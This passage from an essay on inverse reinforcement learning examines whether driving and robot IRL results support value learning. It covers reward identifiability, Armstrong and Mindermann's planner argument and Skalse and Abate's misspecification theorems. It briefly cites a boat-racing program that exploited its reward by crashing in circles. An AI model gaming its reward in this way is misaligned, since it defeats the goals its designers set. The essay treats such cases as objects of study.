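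Wen and colleagues compared five ways of predicting the following car but did not rule out any alternative reward. They could fit one shared reward to both sets of recordings, keeping the motion of the cars in front unchanged. If the shared reward predicted the driving about as well as two separate ones, the recordings would give no reason to think that preferences had changed. The researchers could also check whether their conclusion held across the full set of rewards compatible with the data, a set of the kind Lazzati and colleagues estimate.

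### One more feature

In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig did compare two rewards, to find out whether drivers changing lanes keep further away from cars that behave erratically. They used maximum entropy IRL to fit a baseline reward with five features, then another with two extra features that gave more weight to a possible collision with an unpredictable car. They measured a car's unpredictability by how badly an existing program had predicted its movements over the previous fifth of a second.

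The larger reward fitted better on all seven test sets, which contained 163 lane changes in total. The average improvement was 5.86%, or roughly 30 centimetres on a typical error of 4.4 metres. These lane changes were not in the training data, so the extra features probably carry some information about how people drive.

But this comparison only tests the fit with the new features against the fit without them. Samavi and colleagues acknowledge that any feature sufficiently unrelated to the first five might have improved the fit, and that their study can't show a definitive link. For example, cars that brake or accelerate sharply are harder to predict, so drivers may be reacting to the acceleration itself. The researchers could have compared their features with an acceleration feature, or shuffled the unpredictability scores between scenes and fitted the reward again. If shuffled scores had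 helped about as much, the improvement would have had little to do with unpredictability.

They also found that erratic driving was rare in their recordings, and suggest studying scenes with more of it. That would help, because an average over mostly ordinary lane changes doesn't show whether the improvement came from the few that matter. They are suitably cautious in their conclusion and call for further investigation.

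### Is it worth estimating a reward at all?

In 2013, nine years after Abbeel and Ng's paper, Piot, Geist and Pietquin asked in *Learning from Demonstrations* whether estimating a reward was worth the trouble when a program could copy the expert's actions directly. They remarked that the literature had not really addressed this "quite natural question".

Their theoretical answer favoured copying. If a copying program chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, they prove that its return falls short of the expert's by at most

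$$\frac{2\,\|R\|_\infty\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where the term with double bars is the size of the largest reward. The corresponding bound for an IRL method, SCIRL, has an additional source of error, and its constant can be larger. Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward "only adds errors".

The bounds are weak grounds for this conclusion. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a copier that is wrong 1% of the time has a bound of 200, which is the largest possible difference in return between two policies. The SCIRL bound also concerns a different quantity, the gap between the expert's return and the best possible return under the recovered reward. An all-zero reward would make that gap zero.

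Piot and colleagues then ran experiments on 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states. They trained a copying program and two IRL methods on expert recordings of 50 to 500 steps, and scored the resulting policies under the true reward. Which approach did better depended on the form of that reward:

- When every combination of state and action had its own random reward, copying did better as the amount of data grew.
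- When only a few combinations had a reward, the IRL methods improved and copying got a little worse.
- When the reward depended only on the state, the IRL methods did better than copying.

They also made 50 versions of each problem with altered dynamics, changing the probabilities of moving between states but not which moves were possible. The IRL programs used their recovered rewards to compute new policies for the new dynamics, while the copier kept its old policy. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough data, the IRL policies beat even the expert's original policy, which is the best that any copier could have learned. With the dense random rewards, copying still did better.

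This changed-dynamics test came four years before Fu and colleagues disabled the simulated ant's legs, and it supports IRL for some kinds of task. It also counts against a strong version of the charge, because for both dense and state-only rewards, the approach that did better in the ordinary test also did better in the altered one. An imitation score can therefore help predict transfer, but the results on the disabled ant show that it isn't reliable. For someone studying real drivers, the answer depends on the form of the true reward, which they don't know.

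### Why the practice lasted

The most basic reason is that nobody can observe a human driver's reward. Sierra González and colleagues say this is why they used the same measures as earlier researchers. Driving can be measured to the centimetre, so it is natural to score that instead.

New demonstrations are also expensive, and often impossible to get. Wen and colleagues and Samavi and colleagues used recordings that other people had made, so they couldn't ask the drivers to drive again with extra weight in the car. Lazzati and colleagues say that in most common uses of IRL, the dataset is fixed and researchers have no further access to the expert. Researchers with their own vehicle still have to alter it safely and pay someone to drive it again.

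Simulators remove most of these difficulties, but the usual benchmarks measure a policy's return in the environment where it was trained. That score is easy to calculate for any method, including those that don't learn a reward, so it is convenient for comparing IRL with behavioural cloning or GAIL. But the comparison can't include the learned reward, because only IRL produces one.

Shared measures also tend to persist. Sierra González and colleagues chose their trajectory distance partly because others typically used it, and Wen and colleagues cite three earlier papers to support measuring the gap between cars. Using the same measure makes results easier to compare. A researcher who introduced a changed-dynamics test would have no earlier scores to compare against and would have to rerun everyone else's method. Reviewers probably also encourage shared measures, since they expect a table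 comparing a new method with established ones, but this is an inference that these papers don't document.

Researchers pass on the argument for rewards in much the same way. Lazzati and colleagues cite a survey by Arora and Doshi for the benefit of not having to write a reward by hand, and another by Adams and colleagues for the use of rewards in changed environments. An author can repeat these reasons for wanting a reward in an introduction, then follow the usual practice and test only the policy.

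### In what sense "hid" is accurate

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how IRL papers evaluate their methods. The driving and robot studies described here are mostly well known, so they can show that prominent work judged IRL by imitation, but not how common this was across the field.

It is also hard to show that the practice delayed a solution. Russell raised the ambiguity in 1998, and the precise conditions for resolving it with several experts came more than twenty years later. Better tests might have made the problem more urgent, but the mathematics may simply have been difficult. Lazzati and colleagues say the ambiguity held back the theory of IRL, and don't mention evaluation as a cause.

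So researchers knew about the identifiability problem and admitted it, but their results hid it, because readers can't detect ambiguity in the reward by comparing trajectory errors. Wen and colleagues' error of 0.204 measures how well their model predicts the gap between two cars, but it would be the same if the reward map's brightest spot were at 15 metres.

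## Can these successes be cited as evidence of value learning?

Value learning aims to have a machine learn what people want, so that it can act on those wants in new situations. IRL looks like an obvious method for this, and its best-known successes involve helicopters and cars. Most people who write about value learning have been careful not to cite these successes as evidence that it works.

### Who cites the results, and for what

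A journalist comes closest to making the strong claim. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), a feature about Stuart Russell's approach to AI safety, describes robots that learn from imperfect demonstrations and self-driving cars that back up a little at four-way stops to signal that a human driver can go ahead. The writer then comments that "AI might be surprisingly good at inferring our mindsets and preferences".

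That claim is hedged, and the backing-up example supports only part of it. The car needs to predict how the other driver will respond, which it could do without knowing what that driver values. Dorsa Sadigh, one of the researchers in the article, calls the work "first attempts at formalizing the problem". She had also led the work on the controller whose driver model often crashed when Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt and tested it.

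In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gives two reasons for thinking that value learning may be workable in practice. Books and films contain a huge amount of information about what people do and how others react. Companies also have a strong incentive to get value learning right, because a domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would ruin the industry. Neither reason relies on the robots or any other experimental result. Russell's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* argues that machines should be able to learn our preferences "to the extent that human values are revealed in our behavior", which leaves open how much our behavior reveals about our values.

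Other writers present value learning as work still to do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes preference learning as a research direction that people consider critical for safety. The Gradient mentions flying helicopters as a goal of the early 2000s and lists "reasoning about people's values" among the problems where humans still outperform machines. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL more generalisable than behavioural cloning but inherently ill-posed.

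Even critics of IRL cite the helicopters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) use them as an example of learning "a good reward function, based on demonstrations of correct behaviour". That description is a little generous, since the helicopter researchers chose the penalties themselves, but the claim is about engineering rather than anyone's preferences.

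The word "value" can also mislead. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that Yuan and colleagues found evidence of "bidirectional value learning behavior" between people and a robot. Part of their evidence was how closely the robot's value function matched the true one. Nobody can make that comparison for a pilot or a taxi driver, because their true value functions are unknown.

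More often, people take the step from movement to values without arguing for it. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, an online summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, introduces IRL as a way to understand how a cricket walks over different terrain. Its next example is an assistant learning whether its user prefers a window or aisle seat.

### Four claims

Getting from a machine's behaviour to a person's values takes four separate claims:

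1. The machine's behaviour matches the expert's.
2. The recovered reward predicts what the expert would do on new tasks.
3. The reward stays right when the dynamics change, or when a more capable optimiser uses it.
4. The reward is what the person values.

Most of the driving and robot papers give good evidence that the learned behaviour matches the demonstrations, although the driver models that crashed show that a match isn't guaranteed.

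Several papers also include evidence from new tasks. The taxi and Google Maps studies predicted routes to new destinations, and LittleDog crossed a harder board than the one it trained on. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes IRL as building the assumption that people are agents into a model of their behaviour, which affects how the model generalises. The route results are good evidence that this assumption helps.

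Driving papers can use "generalization" in a weaker sense. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) claims that its method generalizes better than competing methods. The measures in its conclusion are differences in feature totals, distances from human paths and the likelihood of test demonstrations. Good scores on all of these support a claim about predicting similar driving.

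The evidence on new dynamics comes from simulations such as the disabled ant, not from the driving and robot studies, and it is mixed.

Switching to a more capable optimiser can cause trouble even if the machine stays the same. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which a program scored highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. People wrote that reward by hand, but a recovered reward can have the same fault. A weak optimiser may never find the exploit, so its good driving would be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

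None of the studies tested whether the recovered reward matched what a person valued. In the simulations, the expert was usually a program with a known reward, so there were no human values to recover. In the studies of people, the researchers had no independent record of the person's values to compare with the recovered reward.

A reward can also accurately describe what someone values and still fail to match their behaviour. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses, though not on purpose. A program that optimised the player's real goal, winning, would play better moves than the player did. It would therefore score worse on imitation than a program whose reward favoured the player's usual mistakes.

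### A driver who misjudges the risk

The junction example shows why a changed-dynamics test can't determine what a driver values. The log-odds of braking late were c − pw, where c is the penalty for braking early, p is the risk of overrunning the line and w is the penalty for an overrun. This formula assumed that the driver knows the risk.

Suppose instead that the driver believes every risk is k times its real size. The log-odds become

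$$\log \frac{P(\text{late})}{P(\text{early})} = c - k\,p\,w$$

The behaviour now depends only on the product of k and w. A driver who judges risks correctly and has a penalty of 10 drives exactly like one who underestimates every risk tenfold and has a penalty of 100.

| | Judges risks correctly | Underestimates risks tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of braking early | 1 | 1 |
| Overrun penalty | 10 | 100 |
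| Brakes late on a dry road (real risk 0.02) | 69% | 69% |
| Brakes late on a steep hill (real risk 0.1) | 50% | 50% |
| Brakes late on ice (real risk 0.5) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Real expected cost of braking late on a dry road | 0.2 | 2 |
| What a car that knows the real risk should do on a dry road | Brake late | Brake early |

An IRL program that assumes that drivers judge risks correctly will recover a penalty of 10 from either driver. It will predict both of them perfectly on every surface, including surfaces it has never seen. But for the driver who underestimates risks, the recovered penalty is a tenth of its true size, so a car that acts on it will brake later than that driver would want if properly informed.

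Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version of this. They split a person into a reward R and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The program observes only the resulting policy π, where

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward and any policy π, some planner produces π when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. So without assumptions about the planner, a person's behaviour can't rule out any reward, even for an observer who knows their policy perfectly. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

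They list three strange explanations that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

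The last one is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats each reward as if it were its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A careful driver therefore behaves exactly like one who loves crashes and is perfectly bad at getting what they love.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running any explanation produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three strange explanations is the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the explanation with a crash-loving driver is about as simple as the one with a careful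 driver.

They also argue that a realistic explanation is longer than the strange ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. But the argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

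We already assume that people are roughly competent at getting what they want, so we reject the idea that drivers love crashes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and argue that it can't come from observation alone. The driver who underestimates risk is a more practical worry, since many real drivers probably do underestimate it.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

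IRL programs do make assumptions about how people choose. Skalse and Abate study what happens when those assumptions are wrong. Let R\* be the person's true reward, g the way they really turn rewards into behaviour, and f the way the program assumes they do. With unlimited data, the program settles on a reward R_H for which

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The left-hand side is the behaviour the program predicts, and the right-hand side is the behaviour it observes. Because the two are identical, the program can get a perfect imitation score with a wrong model of the person, and the score doesn't show whether the recovered reward is correct.

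Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes in f are harmless. They use two standards: whether R_H has the same best policies as R\*, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Program's assumption about the expert | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None; the assumption can't guarantee the ranking even when it is true |
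| Chooses better actions exponentially more often (Boltzmann rationality) | Any, as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only the amount of randomness |
| Maximises return plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only the weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann result is fairly encouraging. The program can still learn what is best for people who make mistakes, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other in every state. But systematic errors violate this condition. On a dry road, for example, the driver who underestimates risk should brake early but brakes late 69% of the time.

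Programs also have to assume how much a person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate show that, for nearly all natural models of behaviour, assuming the wrong discount or the wrong dynamics removes the guarantee that the best policies will be right.

For example, suppose a driver refuses to pay 1 today to prevent a breakdown in 30 days that would cost them 4. If their discount factor is 0.95 a day, the breakdown counts as only 0.86 today, so refusing makes sense. A program that assumes 0.99 a day will infer that the breakdown would cost less than 1.35. If the car is about to break down now and the repair costs 2, the program will advise against a repair that the driver would pay for.

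These theorems require the best policies to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate at first presumed that a nearly correct discount would give a similar result, but in their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that for most sensible models of behaviour, even a tiny error in the discount or the dynamics can put the recovered reward about half the maximum STARC distance from the true one. This is a worst case, and not every small error does that much damage. But small errors in the discount compound over time. Changing it from 0.99 to 0.98 a day makes an outcome 300 days away count about 21 times less.

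Orsini and colleagues found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. Success with programmed experts, such as the simulated ants, therefore provides little evidence about people, because those experts have no human biases.

### When imitation is enough

One reply is that recovering the true reward doesn't matter if the machine only has to do a familiar job. A self-driving van that delivers parcels on the same streets as the human driver it imitates doesn't need a model of why the driver slows down at a school. Matching the driver is enough, so an imitation test measures the right thing, and Abbeel and Ng's theorem guarantees good performance if its assumptions hold.

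This is correct for that job. An engineer could cite the driving results in support of such a van without mentioning values. But the argument holds whether or not IRL has found the true reward, so it can't show that IRL has found it. Armstrong and Mindermann list three reasons for preferring a reward to a copied policy: the machine has to outperform people, work in new environments or be understandable. People who want value learning usually want at least one of these.

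The van would also copy the driver's mistakes. If the driver brakes late because they underestimate the risk, a perfect imitator will brake late too, and nobody could tell from its score that the driver would have preferred something safer.

### A classifier of human-like performance

Paul Christiano describes Abbeel and Ng's method as imitation in a post on Arbital, but he makes a better case for the method than that description suggests. He calls the weights from each round of the max-margin loop a classifier, because they distinguish the human from the program. The learner then looks for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the human.

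Christiano thinks the classifier can also fairly be called a "reward function", because it should converge on a reward for "successful human-like performance". Such a reward is useful to someone building a safe machine, who may care more about whether it acts acceptably than whether it has an accurate theory of human values. Many safety researchers dismissed imitation because they thought it could never exceed human ability. Christiano replies that the human demonstrators can use AI systems, so the behaviour being copied can improve along with the technology. He calls it an open question whether this would make full use of an AI's abilities.

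Christiano also gives an example where the method fails. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. The classifier may learn that any player who collects a star is human. The program then chases stars and scores very few points, even though it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano suggests that the human inspect what the classifier has learned, play without collecting stars, and then retrain the classifier.

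On this reading, Abbeel and Ng's results are good evidence for what they measured, and the odd weights in their table matter much less. But the star example shows why those weights aren't a list of values. The human may not care about stars at all. In the projection version of the algorithm, the weight on stars is the difference between how often the human and the program collect them. If the program learned to collect them as often as the human does, the weight would fall to zero without any change in how the human feels about stars.

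### Better assumptions and more questions

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it, so perhaps a program with sensible assumptions about people could do the same. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) use a Bayesian method, which starts with probabilities for different preferences and updates them as it observes behaviour. They report that it can determine preferences accurately even when the agent acts suboptimally, and that the resulting policies serve those preferences better than the agent's own behaviour did.

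This goes beyond imitation and shows that suboptimal behaviour isn't a barrier in itself. But the data can correct an assumption only if that assumption affects the predictions. Suppose a program gives a 90% probability to the driver who judges risks correctly and 10% to the one who underestimates them tenfold. Both explanations predict the same braking on every surface, so after a million trips the probabilities are still 90% and 10%.

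Choosing features or restricting the possible rewards has a similar limit. Skalse and Abate find that restrictions leave their results largely unchanged, although very narrow ones can remove some of the problems. For instance, a program that looks for sparse rewards may need less protection against other errors if the true reward is probably sparse, but someone has to know that beforehand. A list of features that works for driving is also weak evidence that anyone could write such a list for a person's values in general.

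Asking people is more promising. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows it. The paper proves that a human who acts as if alone is not playing optimally. In the best solutions, the human actively teaches and the robot actively learns. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) adds models from cognitive science, so that the robot expects the human to choose actions that are easy to learn from.

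Rankings can help as well. Quanta Magazine describes a method from Scott Niekum's laboratory that learns from demonstrations ranked by quality. It looks for rewards that explain the ranking, so it can learn a task without a perfect demonstration.

No amount of observing the two drivers at the junction could tell them apart, but one question could: "If the chance of overrunning the line were exactly 2%, would you brake early?" If they believe the number and act on it without noise, the driver with a penalty of 10 will say no and the driver with a penalty of 100 will say yes.

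It also depends on the new assumption that a considered answer reflects what the driver values better than their braking does. That seems reasonable in this case, but it isn't always. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers can change with the order of the questions, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* adds that people may lack conscious access to their own preferences or have reasons to misrepresent them. Russell thinks robots will probably need much better cognitive models before they can learn from irrational behaviour.

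This is the best of the replies, because it offers a way to get evidence that behaviour alone doesn't provide. But most of the famous driving and helicopter results didn't use such evidence. The quadruped's footstep corrections come closest, though they dealt only with foot placement. Experiments on teaching, ranking and asking would better support this defence of value learning.

### What each test can be cited for

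| Evidence | Claim it can be cited for | What a claim about values would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the expert in the training environment | The method can produce this behaviour under these conditions | A reason to prefer this reward to others that produce the same behaviour |
| Prediction of held-out trajectories | The model predicts these people under similar conditions | The same |
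| New-task test, with the reward optimised afresh | The reward is useful for planning towards new goals or on new maps with this machine | Evidence that the reward doesn't depend on the machine or its planner |
| Changed-dynamics test with a programmed expert | The method can recover a reward that survives this change when the expert fits its assumptions | Evidence from people, who make systematic mistakes |
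| Changed-dynamics test with a human expert | The reward predicts how this person adapts to changes of this kind | A way to tell the person's goals from their mistakes |
| Recovered reward compared with a known true reward | The method can recover rewards of this form from experts of this kind | Evidence that human values have this form and that people act on them in this way |
| Demonstrations combined with teaching, rankings or answers to questions | The reward fits both what the person does and what they say they prefer | Grounds for trusting the assumptions that connect those answers to the person's values |
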